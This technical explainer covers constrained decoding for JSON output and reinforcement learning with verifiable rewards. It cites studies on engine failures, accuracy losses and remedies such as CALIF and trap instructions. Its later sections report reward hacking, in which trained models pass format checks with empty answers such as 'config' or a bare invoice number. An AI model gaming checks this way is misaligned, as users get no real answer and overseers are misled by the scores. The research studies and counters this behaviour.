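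When an engine enforces the schema, nearly every model gets about the same conformance rate, as all four did on OrderBench, the test of restaurant orders. The rate still shows whether the engine and its settings work, but it no longer helps a buyer choose a model.

Enforcement can also prevent a validation failure that would have flagged a problem. If the total on a scanned invoice is illegible, an unconstrained model might write "unreadable", which the validator would reject, and the invoice would go to a clerk. If the engine permits only a number, the model has to write one. A schema that also permits `null` lets the model leave the total blank but doesn't require it to.

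### Why an enforced output can still fail

A mask restricts which token can come next, but it doesn't guarantee that the output will be complete. If an output reaches its length limit after `"total": 2`, the closing bracket is missing and the text doesn't parse. A model or a content filter may also refuse the request, and the service then returns something other than the requested object. In tests by Lee and colleagues, enforcement raised open models' share of valid outputs from 55.7 to 92.2 per cent, but they don't explain why the remaining 7.8 per cent were invalid.

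The engine may also enforce something different from the schema. Geng and colleagues call an engine under-constrained if it allows JSON that the schema forbids, and over-constrained if it blocks JSON that the schema permits. They tested four engines on the 45 categories of the JSON Schema Test Suite. To pass a test, an engine had to allow every valid example and block every invalid one. The table counts the categories in which each kind of failure occurred at least once.

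| Failure | Outlines | Llamacpp | XGrammar | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could not process a schema | 42 | 37 | 3 | 25 |
| Over-constrained | 16 | 18 | 5 | 7 |
| Under-constrained | 8 | 7 | 38 | 1 |

XGrammar processed nearly every schema but allowed some invalid JSON in 38 categories. Guidance allowed it in only one category, but failed to process at least one schema in each of 25 categories. A permissive engine still needs a validator, because the model may write invalid text that the engine allows. The counts date from early 2025, before XGrammar's redesign. They also don't show how often an ordinary schema would fail, because the suite concentrates on unusual cases.

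Over-constraint can lower the conformance rate. In *STAGE*, adding XGrammar to a model already trained for the task reduced its schema-valid rate by four points. This run included all 851 test schemas, 53 of which XGrammar had failed to process in another run, so unsupported schemas may account for some of the loss.

Commercial services accepted a much larger share of schemas from some sources than from others. In Geng and colleagues' early-2025 tests, OpenAI's service accepted 89 per cent of schemas for function calls but 30 per cent of the easier GitHub schemas. Google's Gemini accepted 86 and 8 per cent respectively. About 3 per cent of the easier GitHub schemas that OpenAI's service accepted, and 12 per cent of those that Gemini accepted, did not yield a conforming output. These figures are too old to describe the services on sale now. Before relying on a service, a company should check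 the service's current documentation for which keywords it enforces, whether it rejects or ignores the others, and how it marks a refusal or an incomplete output.

### The first dispute about accuracy

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether enforcing the form of an answer damages its content. They compared free-text answers with answers in formats such as JSON and XML, and found that reasoning declined significantly under format restrictions. They kept the formats simple, with one field for reasoning and one for the answer, so that complex structure would not confound the result.

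Kurt disputed this in *Say What You Mean*, published on the website of .txt, a company that develops structured-generation software. According to Geng and colleagues, Kurt blamed the losses on inadequate prompts, missing context and badly designed schemas. A later blog post, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, accepts that most of the reported loss for Llama 3 8B came from poor prompts, unfair comparisons and misuse of a second model to extract the answers, but still concludes that structured outputs can reduce performance.

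Geng and colleagues then used Kurt's prompts to run Llama 3.1 8B on three of the disputed tasks: joining the last letters of words, tracking swapped objects, and solving school maths problems.

| Task | No engine | XGrammar | Llamacpp | Outlines | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters | 50.7% | 51.2% | 52.0% | 53.3% | 54.0% |
| Swapped objects | 52.6% | 52.7% | 52.6% | 53.0% | 55.9% |
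| Maths | 80.1% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 81.6% | 83.8% |

No engine lowered accuracy, and the largest gain was 3.7 points. The table has no confidence intervals, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. The engines blocked impossible answers, such as a letter outside A to E, which could raise accuracy without improving reasoning.

*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) also reports gains on 99 requests, each with a schema and a correct output. For every model tested, enforcing the request's own schema worked better than enforcing only general JSON syntax, which worked better than no enforcement.

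Geng and colleagues describe how masking tokens that would break the schema could cause an error. A model about to write "89,000" can't use the comma in a JSON number. It might then continue from "89" with one zero too many and write 890000, which conforms to the schema but is ten times too large.

### The constraint tax

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, measured the loss in small models, which companies use on phones and cheap hardware. For a model m, a task t, an enforced format c and a baseline b on the same problems:

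```
tax(m, t, c; b)  = max(0, accuracy(m, t, b) − accuracy(m, t, c))

normalised tax   = tax(m, t, c; b) / max(ε, accuracy(m, t, b))
```

The normalised version expresses the loss as a share of baseline accuracy, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If enforcement improves accuracy, the tax is zero and Ray reports the gain separately. The average tax therefore overstates the average loss whenever some models gain accuracy.

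The main experiment ran three models, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, on 1,000 synthetic problems in each of five modes, which produced 15,000 outputs. The central comparison is between a mode where the prompt asked for JSON and one where an engine enforced a schema that contained only an answer field, with 3,000 outputs each.

| | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
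| Conforms to the schema | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answer in any format | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Conforms and has the right answer | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong-valid rate | 49.5% | 88.9% |

As in the invoice example, the result depends on how answers are scored. Accuracy fell by 8.7 points if right answers in broken JSON count, but only from 12.0 to 11.0 per cent if they don't, and the confidence intervals for those two figures overlap. A company that discards broken JSON would have lost almost no correct outputs, but its parser would have accepted far more wrong answers.

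The averages also hide opposite results. Working back from Ray's published figures gives:

| Model | Right answer in any format, prompt only | Right answer in any format, enforced | Change in valid and correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.6% | 2.7% | −6.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.7% | 11.7% | −12.6 points |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | about 13% | 18.7% | about +16 points |

SmolLM2 improved because it wrote so much invalid JSON when the schema was not enforced. Its accuracy changed on another engine, while the Qwen results stayed much the same.

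The problems were too hard for these models, which limits what we can learn from the averages. In two of the five kinds of task, the models got almost no answers right in either mode. On true-or-false questions, they scored 33 per cent with the schema enforced, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Accuracy fell most clearly on two-step arithmetic, from 32.2 to 5.3 per cent, where a schema with only an answer field leaves no room to work through the steps.

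### Thirty minutes becomes 180

Ray's second experiment used an easier and more practical task. Qwen2.5 1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries with a date, time, duration, attendee and topic. Every output conformed to the schema, both when the prompt requested JSON and when the schema was enforced. But 91.5 per cent of entries were right with the prompt and only 48.0 per cent with enforcement, a drop of 43.5 points, or 48 per cent of the baseline's accuracy. For one request, a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the entry had the right date, time, attendee and topic but a duration of 180 minutes.

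A monitoring system that tracked only conformance would have reported 100 per cent for both versions. It's less clear that masking caused the errors. Every prompt-only output already conformed, so an engine that blocked only invalid tokens would have blocked almost nothing, and the same prompt should have produced nearly the same entries. Either the engine also blocked valid text, for example by fixing the field order or spacing, or something else differed between the two runs.

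The errors also suggest a narrow fault. All 104 wrong entries in the enforced mode had a wrong duration, and 102 of them had no other error. A general loss of ability would probably have affected other fields too. Ray reports this test for one model and doesn't report repeating it on a second engine.

Ray also ran the synthetic problems on Qwen2.5 3B, the largest model in the study. Enforcing the schema raised conformance from 82.6 to 98.9 per cent but lowered answer accuracy from 39.0 to 23.7 per cent, so the loss didn't disappear as the models grew. Ray claims no trend for larger models.

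### The prompt or the mask?

Asking for JSON and enforcing it are separate changes, and either could lower accuracy. Lee and colleagues separated them by testing free text, a prompt that requested a format, and the same prompt with enforcement. Across six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, average accuracy on maths, science and logic problems was 61.5 per cent in free text, 57.3 per cent with the request and 55.7 per cent with both the request and enforcement. The request lowered accuracy by about 4 points, and enforcement lowered it by less than 2 more. Right answers in broken formats counted as correct, so these scores don't show how many more usable answers enforcement produced.

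Newer commercial models did better. With JSON enforced, the accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano differed from free text by −2.0 to +7.6 points, depending on the benchmark. But GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points in maths when the engine enforced XML instead. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". Lee and colleagues think the model's training covered JSON but not other grammars.

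Verma (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request", a chapter of *Inference for Reasoning Models*. The effect of the mask differed between models even in Lee and colleagues' results. Averaged over benchmarks and formats, it lowered OLMo 3 7B's score by about 3 points, while Nemotron 3 Nano did slightly better with it. Llama 3.1 8B also did better with enforcement in tests by Geng and colleagues, so no single figure for the mask's effect applies to every model.

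Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, offer a proof that masking can't reduce accuracy under certain conditions. Let Y be a permitted answer of T tokens, and let Z(t) be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t along that answer:

`P(Y with mask) = P(Y without mask) / [Z(1) × Z(2) × ... × Z(T)]`

Each Z is at most 1, so dividing by the product of the Z values never makes a permitted answer less likely. In the invoice example, the mask removes tokens at only one step, where Z is 0.60, so the probability of the right number rises from 0.45 to 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75.

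The proof assumes that the prompt and any reasoning before the answer stay the same, and that the engine permits the right answer. It also counts a right answer in the wrong format as wrong, which excludes the string "200" and so rules out the drop in score in the invoice example. Because the proof holds the reasoning fixed, it doesn't cover damage to reasoning that the model writes inside the JSON.

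Nguyen and colleagues tested enforcement on open models of up to 32 billion parameters, using the same prompt and expected format with and without it. In the last-letters task, the accuracy of Qwen3.5 9B rose from 89.6 to 91.6 per cent when it reasoned freely first and then put the answer into JSON. The engine also required the answer to have exactly four letters, and such restrictions produced the most consistent gains, up to 17.4 per cent. They help only if something about the right answer is known in advance. A company processing invoices, for example, can list the permitted currencies but not the total.

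Extraction results are less favourable. For the untrained Qwen3 4B in STAGE, enforcement raised schema validity by three points but lowered exact matches by four and value accuracy by two. Under the proof's conditions, an engine that allows every correct output shouldn't lower exact matches, so XGrammar may have blocked some valid text, or the usual way of writing it.

Even a large model can lose accuracy when the schema is enforced. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) reports that Hermes 4, with 405 billion parameters, fell from 92.5 to 35.0 per cent accuracy on the first attempt when an engine enforced the structure. A weaker model rose from 0 to 75 per cent. Retries can also change which method is more accurate. For a list of users, one of the benchmark's four cases, average first-attempt accuracy was 94.8 per cent with plain JSON and 92.9 per cent with enforcement. After retries,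 accuracy reached 100 per cent with enforcement and stayed at 94.8 per cent with plain JSON.

### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

A model writes from left to right, so it can't use reasoning that comes after the answer. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested this by asking for JSON in the prompt, without restricting which tokens the model could generate. On hard maths problems, GPT-4o scored 56.3 per cent in free text and 17.0 per cent when the JSON had only an answer field. Adding a reasoning field raised the score to 58.7 per cent.

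Long schemas can lower scores even when they leave room for reasoning. With Fan's most detailed schema, Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 88.7 to 52.5 per cent. Nearly half of its outputs reached the 2,048-token limit, and it scored 84.0 per cent with a limit of 8,192. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed unaffected in the original batch, where it scored 93 per cent with the detailed schema, but two later runs with that schema scored 60 and 63 per cent. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 96.2 to 91.0 per cent on 133 competition problems, a difference of seven problems that could be due to chance.

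Fan didn't block tokens, so the Opus result provides little evidence about strict enforcement. Lee and colleagues did enforce a format on commercial models, but only on small or fast versions. It is therefore still unclear how much enforcement affects the content that the strongest 2026 models write.

The usual remedy is to let the model solve the problem in free text and apply the schema only to the final object. Ray compared four arrangements on four small models, with 20 problems of each kind:

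| Arrangement | Conforms to the schema | Conforms and has the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| JSON requested in the prompt | 70.0% | 24.5% |
| Enforced schema, answer only | 99.0% | 26.8% |
| Enforced schema, short reasoning and answer | 97.8% | 36.5% |
| Free reasoning, then the schema | 100.0% | 40.7% |

The sample is small, but Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models. When a first call solved the problem and a second call formatted the answer, accuracy was significantly higher than with a single call in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly lower in two. The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens the company pays for. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a cheaper method, in which the engine starts masking only after the model has finished reasoning, within the same output. This added fewer than 15 tokens.

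If a program can already read the first output, ordinary code can format it. Ray did this with the calendar entries, and accuracy stayed at 91.5 per cent because the code copied the values instead of having the model write them again.

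## What changes when conformance is rewarded in training

Constrained decoding leaves the model unchanged, but developers can also train the model by rewarding responses that pass the checks. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, raises conformance rates. However, the model can also learn to neglect whatever the checks don't cover.

### What the reward leaves out

Suppose a company trains a model to write payment reminders. The request is to tell a customer that a payment is late and explain how to pay. The reminder must have at most 50 words and include the invoice number, INV-0042. Training repeats four steps:

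1. The model writes several responses to the same prompt.
2. A program runs the checks on each response.
3. The program rewards each response with the share of checks it passes.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that responses with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

One round might look like this:

| Response | At most 50 words | Includes the number | Reward | Difference from the average |
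|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reminder, 45 words | Yes | Yes | 1 | +0.25 |
| Full reminder, 70 words | No | Yes | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Reminder without the number, 45 words | Yes | No | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| "INV-0042" and nothing else | Yes | Yes | 1 | +0.25 |

The last response is useless to the customer, but training reinforces it as strongly as the first. For a response y and constraints c₁ to cₙ, the reward is:

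`reward = [v(c₁, y) + v(c₂, y) + ... + v(cₙ, y)] / n`

Each v is 1 if the response satisfies that constraint and 0 if it doesn't. The formula doesn't include the request itself. The recipes in *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, and *Rufus-Air* (2026) both use all-or-nothing rewards for constraints that code can check, but the bare invoice number would still earn the full reward under that scheme.

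Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, use Bayes' rule to identify the missing part. If x is the request and c stands for all the constraints, then:

`log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x)`

The left side measures how well y fits the whole prompt. On the right, the first term measures whether y satisfies the constraints, the second measures how likely y would be as a response to the request alone, and the third doesn't depend on y. The reward approximates the first term with the checks but includes no proxy for the second.

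Reward hacking means optimising an imperfect measure until behaviour departs from the real goal. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025), which introduced IFBench, gives an example. The prompt asked what price would earn a flower shop the most, and required certain keywords, at least 972 words and some highlighted sections. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold many times without addressing the pricing problem.

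### High scores for empty answers

Yoon and colleagues first used IFBench, which adds constraints to real user requests, to look for the same weakness in current models. They measured constraint satisfaction as the share of prompts with every constraint met, under loose scoring. To measure response quality, they had three model judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rate from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the request, then averaged the ratings.

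Models that satisfied more constraints tended to give lower-quality responses. All the models tested both with and without constraints answered well when given the request alone. Adding the constraints lowered the quality of their responses, and it fell most for the models that satisfied the most constraints. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with an explanation that scored 9.33 for quality. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which IFBench counts as a success but which scored 2.00 for quality.

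This comparison can't show that training caused the pattern, because the models differ in many other ways. Yoon and colleagues therefore compared the same model before and after reinforcement learning, using three pairs from the Olmo 3 family. The earlier version in each pair had finished direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. In all three pairs, the later version satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers.

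However, only 30,186 of the 104,869 prompts in the reinforcement stage of Olmo 3's reasoning models concerned constraints. The rest covered maths, code and general chat, so the constraint reward may not be the cause. *Olmo 3* also reports results that look less worrying. Between the same two stages, the 7B reasoning model's IFBench score rose from 28.3 to 41.6 per cent, and its score on AlpacaEval 2, in which a model judge compares chat responses, rose slightly from 50.6 to 52.1. But AlpacaEval doesn't add checkable constraints to its prompts, so a model could do well on it and still neglect the request whenever constraints appear.

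### Training on the checks alone

The clearest evidence comes from models that Yoon and colleagues trained. They used Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, each with and without a reasoning stage, and Tülu 3 8B. They trained every model once with the checks-only reward and once with their remedy, CALIF, keeping the other settings the same. The 95,373 training prompts each had one to five constraints.

| Average of the five configurations | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality (1 to 10) |
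|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98% | 4.51 |
| Checks-only reward | 44.93% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64% | 4.59 |

The checks-only reward lowered quality in all five configurations. One IFBench prompt asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, in a list with "!?!?" instead of bullet points. Before training, Qwen3 1.7B defined all four but left out the markers. After checks-only training, it wrote the markers and the four words but no definitions. This response passed the check but scored 1 for quality. The CALIF version gave definitions with the markers and scored 6.

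Constraints that make a good answer impossible, such as a ban on repeating any word in a recipe, don't explain the whole decline in quality. Checks-only training also lowered quality by an average of 1.26 points on prompts where a model satisfied the constraints both before and after training. One such prompt asked the model to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times. Before training, it answered in three sentences that scored 7, and after training its entire answer was "config".

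### How CALIF uses likelihood

CALIF, short for Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following, brings the request back into the reward by measuring how natural a response would be if the user had made the request without constraints. A frozen copy of the original model reads the request alone and calculates the probability of each token in the response. The score is the average of their logarithms:

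`L(y) = [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + ... + log p(token T)] / T`

A score of −1 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 37 per cent, and a score of −5 corresponds to less than 1 per cent. "INV-0042" alone would be a strange reply to a request for a payment reminder, so its score would be low.

The simplest approach is to add a bonus that grows with L. Yoon and colleagues tried this on Qwen3 1.7B, and the model learned to write long, repetitive text because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91, even lower than with the checks alone.

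CALIF therefore sets two limits for each prompt. Before training, the original model writes one response to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone. The frozen copy scores both as answers to the request alone. The first score is the lower bound and the second the upper bound. The reward is then:

```
share of checks passed           if L is below the lower bound
share of checks passed + 0.1     if L is between the bounds
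0                                if L is above the upper bound
```

A response that passes no checks gets no bonus. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, there is no bonus region, and only the upper bound applies.

Suppose the bounds for the payment reminder are −1.5 and −1.0. A full 45-word reminder scores −1.2 and earns 1.1, while the bare invoice number scores −5 and earns 1, so the model now gains more from the full reminder. A text that repeats "Please pay INV-0042" until it becomes predictable scores −0.4 and earns nothing. But a 70-word reminder with a score between the bounds earns only 0.6, so an uninformative answer that passes every check still earns more than a good one that fails a check.

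Both bounds matter, as the results for Qwen3 1.7B show:

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average L | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checks only | 41.44% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checks plus a bonus that grows with L | 36.78% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
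| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Developers often limit how far training can move a model by penalising differences from the original. Strengthening this penalty also protected quality, but at the setting where quality matched the original score of 3.98, constraint satisfaction was 23.00 per cent, less than one percentage point higher than before training.

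On average across the five configurations, CALIF achieved only 43 per cent of the checks-only reward's gain in constraint satisfaction. It also relies on the original model answering requests well, since a response that is likely under that model isn't necessarily correct. If the original model often gives customers the wrong payment instructions, CALIF may reward responses that repeat them.

### How far to trust the quality scores

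GPT-5.6 Sol was the only judge of quality in the training experiments, and no person rated the responses. Its prompt lists depth and creativity among the criteria, which may penalise short responses even when they are adequate. The judges also rated each response against the request without its constraints, so if a user asks for every third word in French, a judge may give a lower score to a response that does this.

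These problems can't easily account for an answer like "config", and other measurements gave similar results. Yoon and colleagues ran three further benchmarks that score responses against detailed lists of requirements, many of which code can't check. This produced 45 scores, one for each metric on each model. Checks-only training improved 14 of them and CALIF improved 40. Pyatkin and colleagues had earlier used GPT-4.1 as the judge and also found that a model answered requests worse after checks-only training than before it. The two studies are not fully independent, since Hamish Ivison worked on both.

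Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, detected the same behaviour without using a model to rate quality. They wrote trap instructions that invite a shortcut, such as a request for a blog title in double angle brackets, "like <<title>>". A program then searched the response for signs of the shortcut, such as the literal text "<<title>>". When scripts alone determined the reward, the share of traps in which the model took the shortcut peaked at 65.7 per cent.

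Together, these results are good evidence that a reward based only on checks can teach small models to neglect the request. They are weaker evidence about the largest models, because Yoon and colleagues trained none above 8 billion parameters and commercial developers don't usually publish their full mix of rewards.

### What training on conformance gains

A reward for conformance misses less of the task when the specification covers most of it. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, collected about 40,000 JSON schemas and trained models to write data that fits them. For most of the content, a model could invent any values the schema allowed. Some tasks also required a particular value, such as a string full of characters that must be escaped in JSON.

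An ordinary validator would give most early attempts zero, leaving the training algorithm with little information about which came closest. Lu and colleagues therefore rewarded the share of the output's tokens that were correct. If the text didn't parse, the program split it at the error and scored the parts. They combined this reward with the score of a reward model that they updated during training. The language model also learned to write comments about the structure as it filled in the fields, which the program ignored during validation.

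| Model | Before training | Trained on examples | Trained with the schema reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, schema tasks | 36.5% | 60.6% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, schema tasks | 28.5% | 56.5% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tool calls | 24.1% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, tool calls | 35.7% | 64.1% | 57.0% |

The tool-call rows come from BFCL-Live, which tests whether a model chooses the right tool and fills in its fields correctly. Before training, the models could barely express a tool call in the required JSON, so part of the gain comes from learning the format. The 8B model scored 70.1 per cent after training, about 16 points above the 53.6 per cent it had scored before training in its usual tool-call format. Its lead over the version trained on examples came mostly from recognising requests that no available tool could handle. For the 3B model, training on examples worked better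 than the schema reward, so the reward doesn't reliably lead to better tool calls.

After training, the 8B model kept most of its other abilities. When it had to answer questions in JSON, its accuracy fell by 5 points on school maths, rose by 2 on harder maths and changed by about a point or less on two general tests. Training also helped with schemas that XGrammar couldn't enforce. Without this training, the original 8B model using XGrammar completed only 7.7 per cent of the schema tasks, because XGrammar didn't support most of the schemas.

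In an experiment on the 3B model, the improvement depended heavily on the design of the reward. After 10,000 samples, a plain pass-or-fail reward raised the model's schema score from 28.5 to 31.2 per cent. With partial credit added, the score reached 35.6 per cent, and with the comments added instead, it reached 44.9 per cent.

### Does the skill transfer to new constraints?

A company that trains a model on its current rules will also want it to follow future rules. Pyatkin and colleagues designed IFBench to test whether models can follow constraints they weren't trained on. They trained models on IFEval's 25 types of constraint and 29 new ones, then tested them on IFBench's 58 types, which the training had not included. Tülu 3 8B improved from 81.1 to 92.2 per cent on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 per cent on IFBench. The IFBench gain is better evidence of transfer, because the model had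 practised the types of constraint in IFEval.

Training on more varied constraints improved results. Training prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than simpler ones, even though no test prompt had more than three. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one trained on the tested range, while training on a wider range that included the tested values worked at least as well. IFEval scores fell most when training left out all length constraints or all keyword constraints. *VerIF* (2025), which trained on five types of constraint, also reported gains on most of the other types in IFEval.

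The same checks can also select examples for DPO. With the same starting version of Tülu 3 and the same prompts, reinforcement learning scored 89.7 per cent on IFEval and DPO scored 79.7 per cent. On IFBench the scores were much closer, at 30.6 and 29.3 per cent, so most of the advantage was on familiar constraints.

IFBench can't distinguish a model that has learned to meet new constraints while answering well from one that has learned to meet them by dropping the answer. A one-word response satisfies any limit on repeated words, including limits the model has never seen. In Pyatkin and colleagues' results, Tülu's score on constraints about words rose from 7.0 to 48.1 per cent, its largest gain in any category. Yoon and colleagues found that checks-only training also raised satisfaction most on word constraints, but it lowered quality most on them too and noticeably shortened responses.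 Some of the apparent transfer may therefore come from a shortcut that also works on new rules.

### Other ways to reward the answer

A second model can judge the answer while code checks the constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues added a preference model, which predicts how highly people would rate a response. A response that earned some reward from the checks received an extra point if its predicted rating was above a threshold, and lost half a point otherwise. The results for Tülu 3 8B were:

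| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checks and preference model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The preference model prevented most of the loss in chat quality, but most of the IFBench gain disappeared too. Yoon and colleagues' CALIF version of Tülu reached a similar 29.8 per cent on IFBench, although the two studies used different settings.

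Guo and colleagues used an intent check instead. A language model judged whether the response did what the user wanted, and a response earned a reward only if it passed this test and all the others. They report that the check reduced the share of traps that caught the model from 14.5 to 7.6 per cent. Training with it raised Qwen2.5 32B's strict IFEval score from 79.5 to 87.4 per cent and left its average on 12 general benchmarks almost unchanged. Without the check, the IFEval score reached 90.0 per cent but the model took many more shortcuts, so ranking the two versions by IFEval score would put the worse one first.

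Language-model judges can also cover constraints that code can't check, such as style. Removing the judge from VerIF's reward lowered its score on CFBench, another instruction-following benchmark, from 72 to 59 per cent. *STAIF* (2026) uses preference training for subjective constraints and verifiable rewards for the rest.

Any judge in the reward brings its false accepts with it. It also costs more to run than CALIF, which reuses the frozen copy that this kind of training often keeps anyway. Yoon and colleagues compared CALIF with a reward based on a 30B judge:

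| Model and reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, CALIF | 29.8% | 5.23 |
| Tülu 3 8B, judge | 26.9% | 5.43 |
| Qwen3 4B with reasoning, CALIF | 43.3% | 4.95 |
| Qwen3 4B with reasoning, judge | 41.0% | 5.32 |

The judge produced slightly better answers, and CALIF produced slightly higher conformance. The judge had an advantage on quality because it used the same rating prompt as the final evaluation.

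Developers can also keep some rules out of the reward and use them only for testing. Guo and colleagues did this with their traps, reasoning that a model could learn to avoid a trap that affected its reward while still using the shortcut behind it. Held-out rules detect shortcuts but don't correct them, and they detect only the ones someone has anticipated. The traps cover copied placeholders, copied section markers, dummy lists and trivial repetition, so they would probably miss an explanation that consists of the word "config". Someone has to read the response alongside the request to catch that.
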